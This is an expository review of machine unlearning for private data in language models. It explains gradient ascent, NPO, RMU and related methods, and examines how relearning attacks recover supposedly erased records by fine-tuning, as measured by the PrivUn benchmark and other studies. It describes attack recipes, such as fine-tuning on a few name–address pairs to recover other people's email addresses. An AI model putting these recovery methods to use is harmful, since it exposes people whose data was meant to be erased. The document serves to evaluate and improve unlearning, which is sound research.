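# Measuring how well machine unlearning resists fine-tuning: the data and compute needed to recover private information

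## Private data in language models and the attempt to remove it

Machine unlearning is the attempt to make a trained model behave as if it had never been trained on certain data. For large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, a common target is private information that the model can reproduce from its training text, such as an email address, a phone number or a date of birth. Most unlearning methods train the model a little further. Anyone with a copy of the model can also train it further, and a short round of this often brings the data back. Researchers therefore judge an unlearning method by how much private data an attacker can recover this way, and by how much data and computation the attacker needs.

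### How a private record gets into the weights

A language model is a very large function whose adjustable numbers are called parameters or weights. Given some text, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). Training adjusts the weights so that the model assigns a higher probability to the token that actually came next at each point in a huge body of text. General patterns, such as grammar or facts that appear in many wordings, are usually enough to predict the next token.

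An invented person, Ines Corvane, has the email address kestrel41@postbox.example. No general pattern links her name to "kestrel41". A model can therefore assign that string a high probability after "write to Ines Corvane at" only if its weights store the string in some form, which is what memorisation means here.

Language models are much more likely to reproduce private information that is repeated in their training data. Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026), in *On the Privacy of LLMs*, prompted seven models whose training data included the public archive of emails from the energy company Enron. The models produced 3 of the 1,806 addresses that occurred once in that data, and 1,191, or about one in four, of the 4,422 that occurred fifty times or more. An address in an email signature can reach such a count because every message and quoted reply copies it. The prompting took no skill,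 since 5,000 blank email headers were enough to draw an average of 374 real addresses from GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters. Makhlouf and colleagues concede that some of these could be correct guesses based on a pattern such as first.last@enron.com. But the models also produced phone numbers, which cannot be guessed from a naming convention, more often when they were repeated, with the rate rising from 1.4% to 26.3%.

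Bigger models memorise more. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) gave models from the Pythia family the text that came just before an email address in their training data. The 160-million-parameter model completed 2.3% of the addresses exactly, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model completed 19.6%. These percentages are rough because the hand-checked sample had only 483 items, including phone numbers and IP addresses. They estimate that the full training collection contains about 12.6 million email addresses.

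### What unlearning is supposed to achieve

Article 17 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, lets people demand the erasure of their personal data under certain conditions (Ren, Xing and colleagues, *SoK*, 2025). The clean way to comply is to remove the records from the training data and retrain the model from scratch. Retraining a large model for every request costs far too much, so researchers are looking for cheaper methods.

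Suppose Corvane makes such a request. Her name paired with her address is a *private record*. The *forget set* is the data whose influence the developer wants to remove, which here includes her record and those of everyone else who made a request. The *retain set* is the data on which the model should perform as well as before. The *original model* is trained on both sets, and applying an unlearning method to it produces the *unlearned model*. When the models and datasets are small enough, experimenters also train a *retrained model* on the retain set alone. It serves as the control because it never saw the forget set, so if asked for Corvane's address, it will probably make one up.

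In *Position*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) propose reserving the word "unlearning" for methods whose result is at least approximately indistinguishable from a model retrained without the data. (Training involves chance, so strictly the comparison is between the ranges of models the two procedures could produce.) By that standard, most of the methods below need other names, such as suppression, obfuscation or refusal. The looser usage is now established, but the objection is reasonable. For example, a model that refuses every question about Corvane differs from the retrained model, which would have guessed.

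### Fine-tuning

Nearly all of these methods are forms of fine-tuning, and so is the attack on them. Fine-tuning means continuing the training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen dataset. The training program takes a handful of examples, the *batch*, and computes the *loss*, a number that is large when the model predicts those examples badly. It then works out the gradient, the direction in which changing the weights would raise the loss fastest, and moves the weights the opposite way:

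$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the *learning rate*, which sets how far the weights move. One such update is a *step*, and one pass through the whole dataset is an *epoch*. A thousand records in batches of 32 make 32 steps per epoch, with the last batch only partly filled. Too high a learning rate ruins the model, and too low a rate takes too many steps. For example, *PrivUn* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how well unlearned private data resists recovery, applies its unlearning methods to a three-billion-parameter Llama model with a learning rate of 0.00001 and batches of 32. It runs gradient ascent and NPO, both described below, for at most ten epochs.

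Updating billions of weights takes a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of that by leaving each large weight matrix $W$ fixed and training two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product it adds, so that the model computes with $W + BA$. If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096, it has about 16.8 million entries. With a width of 8 for the thin matrices, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. This helps an attacker with limited computing resources. LoRA is less suitable for a developer who wants to erase something because the original weights stay frozen, so it cannot truly erase what they hold, as Ren and colleagues point out. If the developer ships the added matrices as a separate file, deleting the file restores the original model.

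### The main families of methods

Gradient ascent (GA) runs training backwards. Write $x$ for the question "What is Ines Corvane's email address?", $y$ for the true address, $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ for the probability that the model gives to $y$ after $x$, and $D_F$ for the forget set. Ordinary training minimises the average of $-\log \pi_\theta(y|x)$. GA flips the sign and minimises

$$L_{GA}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_F}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)\right]$$

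which drives the probability of the address towards zero. The trouble is that the logarithm has no floor, so the push continues at full strength long after the address has stopped appearing. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, found that the model's general performance soon collapses and that its output turns to gibberish. Developers often add an ordinary training loss on the retain set to hold the model together, a combination known as gradient difference.

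Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is the repair that Zhang and colleagues proposed. It compares the current model with a frozen copy of the original, $\pi_{ref}$:

$$L_{NPO}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_F}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y|x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

This loss cannot fall below zero. If $r$ is the ratio inside the brackets, differentiating shows that NPO pushes in the same direction as GA for each record, but with a weight of $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$, which starts at 1 and shrinks as the address becomes less probable. The weight shrinks more slowly for smaller $\beta$, and NPO becomes GA as $\beta$ approaches zero. At $\beta = 0.1$, the setting in *PrivUn*, the weight is still almost a fifth of its initial value when the address has become ten billion times less probable than at the start. Even so, Zhang and colleagues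 prove that NPO drifts towards collapse exponentially more slowly than GA.

Other methods train the model to output something else. "I don't know" training is ordinary fine-tuning with a refusal in place of the address, and random labelling uses a random wrong answer instead. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), developed for fitting models to human preferences, raises the probability of a refusal relative to that of the true address. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is DPO without the refusal.

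Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) alters a model's hidden states, the long lists of numbers it computes at each layer between input and output. RMU trains the model so that, at one chosen layer, forget-set text produces a hidden state close to a fixed random one, while retain-set text produces nearly the same hidden state as before. The later layers then receive noise instead of the cue for Corvane's address.

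### Hidden or removed

An unlearned model may stop giving a person's address because the information is gone from its weights. Or the weights may still contain the address, and the fine-tuning used for unlearning may only stop the model from giving it in response to that question. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, count information as removed only if the unlearned weights would have been the same, apart from random variation, had the address been different. Otherwise, the information is only hidden and can be recovered.

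A model can satisfy the GA loss by merely hiding what it learned. Ren and colleagues describe the loss as, in effect, training the model to make errors whenever a forget-set question is in the prompt. They cite work which found that, in the hidden states of unlearned models, forget-set questions cluster far from questions about people who were never in the training data, so the model still distinguishes the two. Putting a forget-set question next to a harmless one also spoils the answer to the harmless one. Corvane's name would not have this effect if no trace of her were left in the model.

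An unlearned model can pass a forgetting test in one language and fail it in another. In *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, Lizzo and Heck (2026) unlearned facts about fictitious authors from a Llama 3 model, in English. The resulting model passed a standard forgetting test in English, Spanish, Italian and Hindi written in Latin letters, but failed in Hindi written in its own script. The test compares the model statistically with one that never trained on the facts, so a model can fail without printing the answers. Even so, the failure in Hindi means that the pass in English was weak evidence that the facts had been removed from the weights.

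The best evidence comes from experiments in which the researcher knows beforehand whether the model still encodes the facts. *Compared to What?* (Kaleem, 2026) taught two small models, GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-0.6B, the birth cities of invented people. It then unlearned 48 of these people while keeping the lower layers frozen, which ensured that the facts were still encoded there. For comparison, it used a retrained model that had never learned them. The unlearned and retrained models were nearly impossible to tell apart on ordinary questions, with separation scores of 0.52 to 0.55, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Rewording the questions barely helped (0.51 to 0.58). After fine-tuning on half of the forgotten people, the unlearned model improved on the other half more than the retrained model did, which raised the scores to between 0.65 and 0.80.

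These models were arguably set up to hide facts, and a theoretical argument has the same limitation. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) derives bounds under which the output can reveal almost nothing about a fact while the hidden states keep it, because different parts of the network govern the two. Unlearning methods, however, usually change more than the last stage. Kaleem also ran NPO across whole networks, and RMU on Qwen3. Simple classifiers reading the hidden states then found no more trace of the birth cities than in the never-taught model, so by that measure the facts looked gone. Both methods still left models that relearned the facts faster than the never-taught one, clearly for RMU (0.82) and more modestly for NPO on Qwen3 (0.58 to 0.61). These are tiny models and one-word facts, and it is unclear how far the numbers carry over to large models.

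Kaleem's models showed one sign of hidden facts that can be detected without fine-tuning. The Qwen3 models with hidden facts gave the correct city a probability about 25 orders of magnitude lower than the never-taught model did. A model with no information about a person would have no basis for singling out that person's birthplace as unlikely. However, this signal is not visible from the answers alone, and it appeared in every unlearned model, so it does not indicate how much information an attacker could recover.

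Even if a model's outputs perfectly match those of a model that never learned the information, this does not show that the information is gone. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) reports that models matched to the outputs of an ideal reference model still kept latent abilities that an adversary could recover, though this finding concerns capabilities rather than private data.

### Why private records are a special case

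Facts in general knowledge are connected, so a model that has lost the sentence "Paris is the capital of France" can reconstruct it from many others about French government or the Eiffel Tower. Private records are mostly what Chen and colleagues call isolated knowledge, because nothing else in the training data implies, for example, that Corvane uses kestrel41.

This makes them useful for testing whether unlearning has removed information or only hidden it. If an attacker fine-tunes a model on other people's records and the model then outputs Corvane's address, the fine-tuning cannot have taught it the address, so the address must already have been in the weights. Deeb and Roger built one of their datasets for this purpose, pairing random names with random years of birth so that no entry could help a model predict another.

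Real email addresses are not random, however. In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked multilingual models, in 32 languages, for the email addresses of named people. Few attempts succeeded (about 0.06% for the largest model), and roughly 80% of the successes were Gmail addresses, mostly built from the person's name. Success fell to almost nothing when the prompt contained little of the address, and models given much of an address could complete it even if it had never been in their training data. Luo and colleagues conclude that earlier work considerably overestimated memorisation.

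That is hard to reconcile with the Enron phone numbers if it means that models memorise almost no private data. It is consistent with them if it means that models memorise a small, heavily repeated part of that data. In the Enron experiments, the most frequent fifth of addresses made up 83% of those recovered. Under either reading, a model could produce ines.corvane@gmail.com with no trace of her in its weights, but almost certainly not kestrel41@postbox.example. A count of recovered addresses includes both kinds, so it needs to be compared with the retrained model's score.

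## A benchmark that records recovery and its cost

In the benchmark *PrivUn*, Chen and colleagues used 19 methods to unlearn email addresses and other private data from a language model, then tried to recover the data. They ran the same attack on a retrained model for comparison. For each method, they recorded the recovery rate after fine-tuning and the number of examples and epochs used. They conclude that nearly all the methods hide private records without removing them. The recovery rates mostly support this conclusion, but the example and epoch counts support less than they appear to.

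### How the experiment works

Chen and colleagues made the original model by training Llama-3.2-3B for five epochs on a mixture of Enron emails and news articles. The emails are the forget set and the news is the retain set, so the retrained model is the same Llama trained only on the news. They extracted pairs of a person and a private attribute from the emails and turned each pair into a question of the form "Tell me the [attribute] of [person]". There are about 4,100 such records, judging by the percentages they report.

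No developer could find every private record in a training set drawn from the whole web. Chen and colleagues therefore apply each method only to a "known" part of the forget set, then score both that part and the "unknown" rest. When 20% of the set is known, about 820 records are known and 3,280 are unknown.

Eleven of the methods change the training objective or edit the weights. GA, NPO and DPO each come in a plain version, a version with an ordinary training loss on the news, and a version with a penalty for drifting from the original model's output probabilities (a KL penalty). The other two are RMU and the task-vector method, which trains a copy of the model until it overfits the forget set, then subtracts the resulting change in the weights from the original model.

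The remaining eight fine-tune the model on replacement answers, with or without a training loss on the news. The replacements are random answers, "I don't know", the true answers reassigned to the wrong people (random mapping), or answers the model gives after a correction for what an overfitted copy has learned (the Who's Harry Potter method).

Chen and colleagues then test each model in three ways. They ask the question directly, they ask it after a few solved examples in the prompt, and they ask it after fine-tuning the model. The recovery rate for fine-tuning is

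$$Rec_{FT} = \frac{1}{|D_F|}\sum_{q \in D_F} \mathbf{1}\left[\text{private attribute} \in f_{ft}(q)\right]$$

where $f_{ft}$ is the fine-tuned model, $q$ is the question about one record in the forget set $D_F$, and the bracketed term is 1 if the model's answer contains the true attribute and 0 if it does not. The other two tests use the same fraction without the fine-tuning. If "kestrel41@postbox.example" appears in the answer to the question about Ines Corvane, her record counts as recovered. A near miss such as "kestrel14" counts for nothing.

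Each fine-tuning result appears with the number of examples and epochs used, so "|D| = 50, 3e" means 50 fine-tuning examples and three epochs. The equivalent measure for the second test was meant to be the number of examples in the prompt, but the results tables leave it out.

### What fine-tuning brought back

The table below covers the known records at 20%, except that the rates for the original and retrained models cover the whole forget set. The last column gives the average ROUGE score on questions about the news. ROUGE measures word overlap with the correct answer.

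| Model | Direct question | Examples in prompt | After fine-tuning | Epochs of attack | News score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.53% | 29.94% | 60.60% | 3 | 27.35 |
| Retrained | 0.02% | 4.95% | 13.14% | 3 | 26.69 |
| GA | 0.49% | 0.49% | 54.27% | 10 | 26.71 |
| NPO | 0.49% | 0.24% | 56.83% | 3 | 23.78 |
| DPO | 0.00% | 30.61% | 65.98% | 10 | 9.97 |
| RMU | 0.00% | 0.00% | 18.32% | 10 | 8.35 |
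| "I don't know" | 16.71% | 32.56% | 67.68% | 3 | 28.95 |
| Random mapping | 30.73% | 38.05% | 25.85% | 3 | 29.09 |

GA and NPO seem to remove almost all of the 820 addresses until the models are fine-tuned. Direct questions recover only about four addresses from each model, and adding examples to the prompt recovers no more. Fine-tuning on 50 records then recovers about 445 addresses from the GA model and 466 from the NPO model.

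DPO is more fragile, since a few examples in the prompt recover 30.61%. It also ruins the model's answers about the news, while the model's score on MMLU, a general multiple-choice exam, stays level (54.21, against 52.59 for the original model). Most likely the model has learned to refuse open questions in general, and anything that shows it how to answer them undoes the refusal. "I don't know" training and random mapping fail the first test, since both raise direct recovery above the original model's level, probably by giving the model practice at this kind of question.

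RMU resists fine-tuning far better than most of the other methods but has the worst news score in the table. A damaged model may be unable to give an address for reasons unrelated to forgetting. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports a relearning attack on 11 versions of Llama-3.1-8B after attempts to unlearn hazardous knowledge. The versions whose general behaviour had collapsed recovered little, while RMU's version, which had not collapsed, regained 27 percentage points of accuracy on a modest budget. RMU's low rate in *PrivUn* may therefore be due in large part to the damage, although an MMLU score of 50.45 shows that the model was far from useless.

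Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPT-2-Large, an older and smaller model, where the problem is clear. After GA on half the forget set, fine-tuning recovered only 0.24% of the known records, and the news score was zero. They take the GPT-2 results as confirmation that their findings hold across architectures. That conclusion is generous, because fine-tuning recovered 42.07% of the records from the retrained GPT-2 and 46.72% from the original, so nearly everything the attack recovered from GPT-2 could have been guesswork.

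A test on TOFU is more convincing. TOFU is a set of 4,000 questions about fictitious authors, and Chen and colleagues used the 424 that concern dates of birth and birthplaces. The original model answered 42.45% of these directly and 41.75% after fine-tuning. The retrained model answered none directly and 2.13% after fine-tuning, so few correct answers come from guessing. GA on 20% of the records reduced direct recovery to zero, and fine-tuning then brought back 26.19% of the known records. Fine-tuning raised recovery from 0% to 32.14% after DPO, and from 5.95% to 38.10% after NPO.

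### The gap and the layers

Chen and colleagues treat the gap between direct and fine-tuned recovery as a sign of "shallow forgetting". This gap exceeds 50 points for 15 of the 19 methods on the known 20% of the Enron records.

This gap is less damning than it sounds, because the gap measured the same way for the original model, which had no unlearning, is 46 points. The original model had the addresses in its weights but still failed to give most of them when asked, so part of what fine-tuning does is teach a model how to answer this kind of question. Five of the 15 methods also left direct recovery above 12%, which means that they had hidden almost nothing. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) points out that such gaps are hard to interpret when models start from different accuracies, and compares recovery only between models that had nearly the same accuracy before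 the attack.

The fine-tuned rate is better evidence on its own. The GA model's rate of 54.27% is much closer to the original model's (60.60%) than to the retrained model's (13.14%).

To find out where the addresses survive, Chen and colleagues compared the unlearned models with the original layer by layer, using centred kernel alignment (CKA). Feed the same inputs to two models and collect the hidden states at one layer in two matrices, $X$ and $Y$, with a row for each input and each column shifted to have a mean of zero. In its common linear form,

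$$CKA = \frac{\lVert X^{\top}Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A value of 1 means that the two sets of hidden states have the same shape, apart from rotation and overall scale.

Methods that train on replacement answers barely changed any of the model's 28 layers. With NPO, similarity stayed above 0.98 until layer 24, where it dropped sharply. With RMU, it fell to 0.83 at layer 20. Chen and colleagues infer that most methods alter only the last stage before the output and leave the private information intact in earlier layers, where fine-tuning can reach it.

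The location of the changes is plausible, since *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, which extends TOFU to five languages, also finds that unlearning acts mainly in the later layers. But the RMU result partly reflects the set-up. Chen and colleagues computed RMU's loss at layer 20 and updated only layers 20 to 27, so the similarity had to drop there. Every layer below 20 kept its original weights, which weakens the idea that RMU resists the attack because it forgets more deeply.

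CKA also has a more general problem, because hidden states can change shape without losing information. In *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) tested how well 20 measures could distinguish models trained on the TOFU forget set from models that were not. CKA had a separation score of only 0.648, and it ranked last overall when they also counted stability.

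Their alternative is to take the hidden states of an unlearned model at one layer, insert them into the original model, and see whether it can still produce the answer. If it can, the hidden states still contained the information. This method scored 0.971. When they applied it to a model trained to answer "I don't know", they found that, on questions about names, books and biographical details, the model had lost less than 5% of the information a retrained model would lack. This is better evidence of shallow forgetting than CKA provides, at least for that unlearning method.

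Chen and colleagues built a method of their own on the diagnosis, representation anchoring unlearning (RAU). RMU pushes hidden states towards noise. RAU pulls them towards those of the base model, the Llama that had not yet trained on the emails:

$$L_{anchor} = \sum_{l=l_0}^{l_{out}} \alpha_l \left\lVert h_l - h_l^{base}\right\rVert_2^2$$

Here $h_l$ is the hidden state at layer $l$, $\alpha_l$ is a weight for that layer, and $l_0$ is the layer where the anchoring starts. When anchoring started at layer 20, fine-tuning recovered 34.14% of known and 30.39% of unknown records, and the news score was 27.70. That is worse protection than RMU gives, but the model still works. When anchoring started at layer 16 or 24, recovery of the known records went back up to 47.80% and 49.14%, respectively. RAU needs a copy of the model from before it trained on the private data, which a developer doesn't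 have if that data was in the pretraining text.

### Forgetting that spreads to other records

Unlearning the known records also suppressed the unknown ones. When GA was applied to a known 20% of the records, direct recovery of the 3,280 untargeted records fell to 0.43%. It fell below 1% even when only 5% were known. Fine-tuning then restored both groups almost equally, recovering 54.27% of the known records and 54.68% of the unknown ones.

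Chen and colleagues call this a ripple effect, and they wanted to know what links the records that a model forgets together. They measured forgetting with a *forgetting score*, the drop in the log-probability that the model gives to the attribute $y$ after the question $x$:

$$FS(x,y) = \log P_{original}(y|x) - \log P_{unlearned}(y|x)$$

Each $P$ is the product of the probabilities of the attribute's tokens. If the probability of Corvane's address falls from one in ten to one in a million, the score is the natural logarithm of 100,000, or about 11.5.

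Chen and colleagues drew a network of who had emailed whom at Enron and found almost no correlation (−0.05) between a person's place in it and the forgetting score. One of the people with the strongest links to the known set had a score of −3.74, so that person's address became more likely after unlearning. Similarity between hidden states predicted the score a little better, with a correlation of at most 0.36. The best predictor was the dot product between the gradient for an unknown record and the average gradient for the known ones. Its correlation with the forgetting score was 0.73 under GA and 0.55 under NPO.

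The GA figure is roughly what calculus would lead one to expect. Let $L_i$ be the negative log-probability of record $i$'s attribute. A GA step on record $j$ moves the weights by $\eta\nabla L_j$, which changes the loss on record $i$ by

$$L_i(\theta + \eta\nabla L_j) - L_i(\theta) \approx \eta\,\nabla L_i \cdot \nabla L_j$$

The left side is record $i$'s forgetting score after that step, and the right side is the dot product scaled by the learning rate. So the correlation shows that this approximation holds fairly well over a whole unlearning run. It is weaker evidence about how a model stores addresses.

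The same equation with its sign reversed describes the attack. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Sleeping Secrets* that fine-tuning on one set of records can make a different set more probable if the two sets' gradients align closely enough, even when the sets share no names or answers. In GPT-2 Medium, the gradient from real name–address pairs had a cosine similarity of 0.805 with the direction that would recover other people's addresses. This alignment would explain how fine-tuning on 50 records can recover thousands.

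A simpler explanation may be that GA just teaches the model not to answer "Tell me the email address of", whoever the person is. All the Enron questions share one template, and the retain set is news, so nothing in the training rewards the model for still giving anybody's address. If so, both forgetting and recovery would spread to everyone. A retain set with some name–address pairs would have helped to distinguish the two explanations.

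A developer can use this effect whatever its cause. Chen and colleagues ran GA on only the 10% of records whose gradients best matched the average, and fine-tuning then recovered 32.19%, about the same as after GA on a random half of the forget set. Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks* that a random 5% was usually enough to unlearn hazardous knowledge and copyrighted text, given more epochs. But some of their models that had unlearned from so little data relearned faster and further when fine-tuned on school mathematics problems, so using less data may make unlearning less resistant to fine-tuning.

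### What the cost column records

Every entry in the cost column has 50 examples and either three or ten epochs, so each result is a single point on a curve of recovery against data and compute. Ten records might have recovered nearly as much from the NPO model, or 500 might have recovered nearly everything. The least data and compute needed to recover a given share of the records is unknown for all 19 methods.

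The budgets also differ between methods. At 20%, Chen and colleagues attacked six of the Llama models for ten epochs and the other 13 for three, and they give no rule for the choice. GA may well be harder to reverse than NPO, even though the two look equally weak in the table above, because the attacker did more than three times as much training on the GA model.

The retrained model had only three epochs, which leaves the methods attacked for ten without a matching control. This matters most for RMU, whose 18.32% is just five points above the retrained model's rate. (Epochs are not yet a measure of computation either; converting them into arithmetic operations takes further assumptions.)

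A better design tracks recovery as the attack proceeds. In *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026), the attacker fine-tunes every unlearned model on 40 of the 400 forget-set examples, in batches of four. The paper measures recovery after 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps and rescales each measurement so that 0 means no recovery and 1 means a full return to the original model. The score is the area under the resulting curve, so a method that delays recovery scores better even if the attacker eventually succeeds.

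Chen and colleagues do not say where the 50 records come from, or whether these are among the records they later score. Overlap would inflate the recovery rate, because the attacker would be training the model on some of the answers. Overlap cannot matter much on Enron, because even if all 50 were among the 820 known records, they could add at most about six points, and recovery was just as high on the unknown records.

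For TOFU, by contrast, the known part has only about 84 records, and the results don't list the resources used for recovery. For all five methods that Chen and colleagues tested, the attack recovered known records at a much higher rate than unknown ones (26.19% against 8.82% for GA), although the known records were the ones the developer had tried to erase. The difference amounts to between 15 and 27 records, depending on the method. If the attacker also used 50 records here and took them from the known part, that alone could explain the difference. Li and colleagues avoid this uncertainty by reserving 50 Enron pairs for the attacker and scoring 100 others.

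### An unstable score and its possible substitutes

Chen and colleagues warn that recovery by fine-tuning is "unstable and sensitive to fine-tuning samples". For random mapping, for example, fine-tuning recovered 25.85% of the known records when 20% of the forget set was known, fewer than a direct question had recovered. When 50% was known, the same attack recovered 62.46%.

At 50%, GA and NPO with the KL penalty produced models that differed in how much fine-tuning recovered on the same nominal budget, with 64.31% from the GA model and 38.27% from the NPO model. The other tests didn't show this difference. The two models had identical rates on both the direct and in-context tests, and both had the same news score as the original model, so neither method seemed to have done much.

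Chance variation in which records are recovered cannot explain the swings in *PrivUn*, since with about 2,050 known records it would move a rate by only about a point. The rates are also averages over three runs, with no spread reported. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned five models on real Enron pairs with LoRA, the standard deviation over three random seeds was between 0.6 and 1.2 points, but they used the same 50 pairs each time. In a related experiment, they trained all the weights on data the models had generated themselves, and the standard deviation reached 7.4 points. The swings in *PrivUn* may therefore come from the choice of records, the fine-tuning method, or both.

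Some of the reported results may be clerical errors. At 50%, the in-context rates for four methods are the same to two decimal places for Llama and GPT-2-Large. Two such different models would not produce that by chance, so at least one set of numbers was probably copied by mistake.

Chen and colleagues offer the forgetting score as a more robust alternative. It needs no attack, so it does not depend on the attacker's sample, but it also cannot show what an attacker would recover. Chen and colleagues read a higher score as more effective forgetting, but GA can raise the score without limit. Kaleem's models with hidden facts would have had very high forgetting scores, because they gave the right answers a far lower probability than the never-taught model did.

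The score relies on raw probability, which is a middling measure. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 measures on 30 models trained on a set of facts and 30 that were not. Probability separated the two groups with a score of 0.82.

Chen and colleagues reject another common substitute, membership inference, which estimates whether a given text was in the training data. They consider a version called Min-K, which looks at the least probable tokens in a text, on the theory that these tokens get higher probabilities if the model was trained on the text. They report that Min-K scored 0.436 at distinguishing training records from others on the original model and 0.424 on an unlearned one, both below the 0.5 expected from random guessing, and conclude that it cannot detect unlearning.

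This is weak evidence against the method. A score below chance on a model that certainly trained on the records may just mean that the comparison records were a poor match. In tests by Dorna and colleagues, Min-K separated trained models from untrained ones with a score of 0.93, among the best of the 12. However, its results on unlearned models often failed to hold after further fine-tuning or compression to four-bit precision. A stronger membership test, in *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning*, still detects unlearned texts with very high confidence.

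The better reason to leave out membership inference is that it doesn't measure whether private information can be recovered. Someone could learn that Corvane's record was in the training data without learning her address.

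## The attacker's data: how many examples, and of what kind

Every attack in *PrivUn* used 50 examples, but how hard it is to get 50 examples depends on what they are. Records from the emails that the developer tried to erase may be very hard to get, whereas anyone who can run the model can generate 50 lines of its output.

Suppose an attacker wants Ines Corvane's email address. The attacker could fine-tune the unlearned model on her record, on other people's records from the same training data, on public text about a related subject, on unrelated text, or only on the model's own output. These options are ordered by how much the attacker must already know, from the most to almost nothing.

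Fine-tuning on the person's own record does not count as recovery, because the attacker already has the address and the model would learn it even if unlearning had removed every trace. With other kinds of data, an attack counts as recovery only if the examples neither contain nor imply the address, and if a model that had never seen the address would be worse at producing it after the same training.

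### Other people's records

This kind of attack began with *The Janus Interface* (2023), in which Chen, Yan and colleagues studied ordinary forgetting, without an unlearning method. They trained GPT-2 models on half of a collection of Enron emails, then on Wikipedia articles until the models' predictions of Enron text stopped getting worse. By then, GPT-2 Large gave the right address for only about 7 of 10,097 people when asked directly.

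The attacker in *Janus* has a few name–address pairs from the training data and writes each one as a sentence, such as "the email address of John Smith is jsmith1@enron.com". The attacker fine-tunes the model on these sentences for two or three epochs, then prompts it with the same opening with someone else's name. The score leaves out the attacker's own pairs.

With a single pair, GPT-2 Large recovered 15.47% of the addresses. Ten pairs raised this to 30.61%, and 30 pairs to 32.10%.

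One pair cannot contain the addresses of 1,500 other people, but training on it can teach the model what kind of answer to give, which might make stored addresses accessible again. It can also teach the model that an Enron address combines a person's name with @enron.com, which would help any model guess addresses. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and repeat the test on addresses outside enron.com. On GPT-2 XL, the largest model, recovery was 35.19% (about 3,550 people) for all addresses but only 3.71% (about 122 of 3,283) for the non-Enron ones.

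The experiment did not test a model that had never seen the emails, so it is unclear how much of the 35.19% came from guessing, but it could be a lot. The retrained model in *PrivUn* reached 13.14% after fine-tuning, without ever having trained on an Enron email. GPT-2 Large gave 18.11% of all the addresses with five examples in the prompt, which do not change the model's weights.

Fine-tuning did help on the non-Enron addresses, which are a better test. Twenty examples in the prompt recovered 0.24% of them from GPT-2 Large, while fine-tuning on 20 examples recovered 2.13%. On usernames paired with US social security numbers, the same attack on GPT-2 XL raised the number recovered from about 1 to about 34 out of 1,618. That is still few, but nobody can work out a nine-digit number from a username. In a third dataset, which pairs people in European court judgments with places, recovery reached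 6.16%. Chen and colleagues treat these pairs as free of exploitable patterns, which seems wrong, since a surname is often a good clue to a country.

*Janus* compares three sources of fine-tuning data: records from the model's training data, real records that the model never saw, and random strings. The training records brought the hidden states closest to those of the model before unlearning. Unseen records and random strings did about equally well up to layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, after which the random strings did much worse. *Janus* concludes that training records work best, but this comparison relies entirely on CKA, the similarity measure that did so badly in Lee, Kim and Jo's tests. It includes no recovery rates for unseen records or random strings, so it doesn't show how much less private information an attacker would recover by using them.

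The attacker also needs to know whom to ask about. Chen and colleagues tried to remove this requirement by fine-tuning on 30 sentences such as "the person name in the United States is John Smith", then replacing the country with random strings. In 10,000 queries, GPT-2 XL produced 1.22% of the names in the Enron data, up from 0.08% with an empty prompt. Only about one output in six was a real name from the data, and the attacker would have no way to tell which.

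### Text on a related subject

An attacker may have part of the forget set but not the part containing the information they want. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) used gradient ascent to make Phi-1.5, a small model, forget ten of the fictitious authors in TOFU. For each author, they picked one book and withheld from the attacker every question that mentioned it.

One of these authors, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, is credited with "Promise by the Seine" and "Le Petit Sultan". Prompted to complete a list of his books, the unlearned model produced "Tensor Law". After the attacker fine-tuned it on questions that mentioned only "Promise by the Seine", it output "Le Petit Sultan". The author doesn't exist and the attacker's data didn't include that title, so it was almost certainly still in the model's weights. The attack worked more than 70% of the time after brief unlearning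 and less often after longer unlearning.

Hu and colleagues also got a Llama 2 model to name Hermione Granger after fine-tuning it on Harry Potter excerpts that left out every sentence with her name. This is weaker evidence, because Llama 2's original training data must have mentioned her in many places besides the unlearned text.

Fine-tuning on public text can also work. After gradient ascent on hazardous biology and cybersecurity material, a model's answers scored 1.27 on a ten-point scale. Fine-tuning on general paragraphs based on public articles raised the score to 6.2, though none of the paragraphs directly answered a test question. However, facts in biology are connected, so a model might infer some of the answers from the new text. It could not infer "kestrel41" from public text about Corvane's employer.

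A toy experiment by Hu and colleagues comes closer to private records. They trained Llama-2-7b on long lists of first names in which "Anthony" was sometimes followed by "Mark", then unlearned the lists until the pair never appeared. The attacker fine-tuned the model on the same lists, each cut off just after "Anthony". This data did not contain "Mark", but the model began to produce it again. The pair came back more often if it had occurred more times in the original lists. After the longest attack, it appeared in 100% of tests for seven occurrences, 97% for five, 23% for three and 0% for one.

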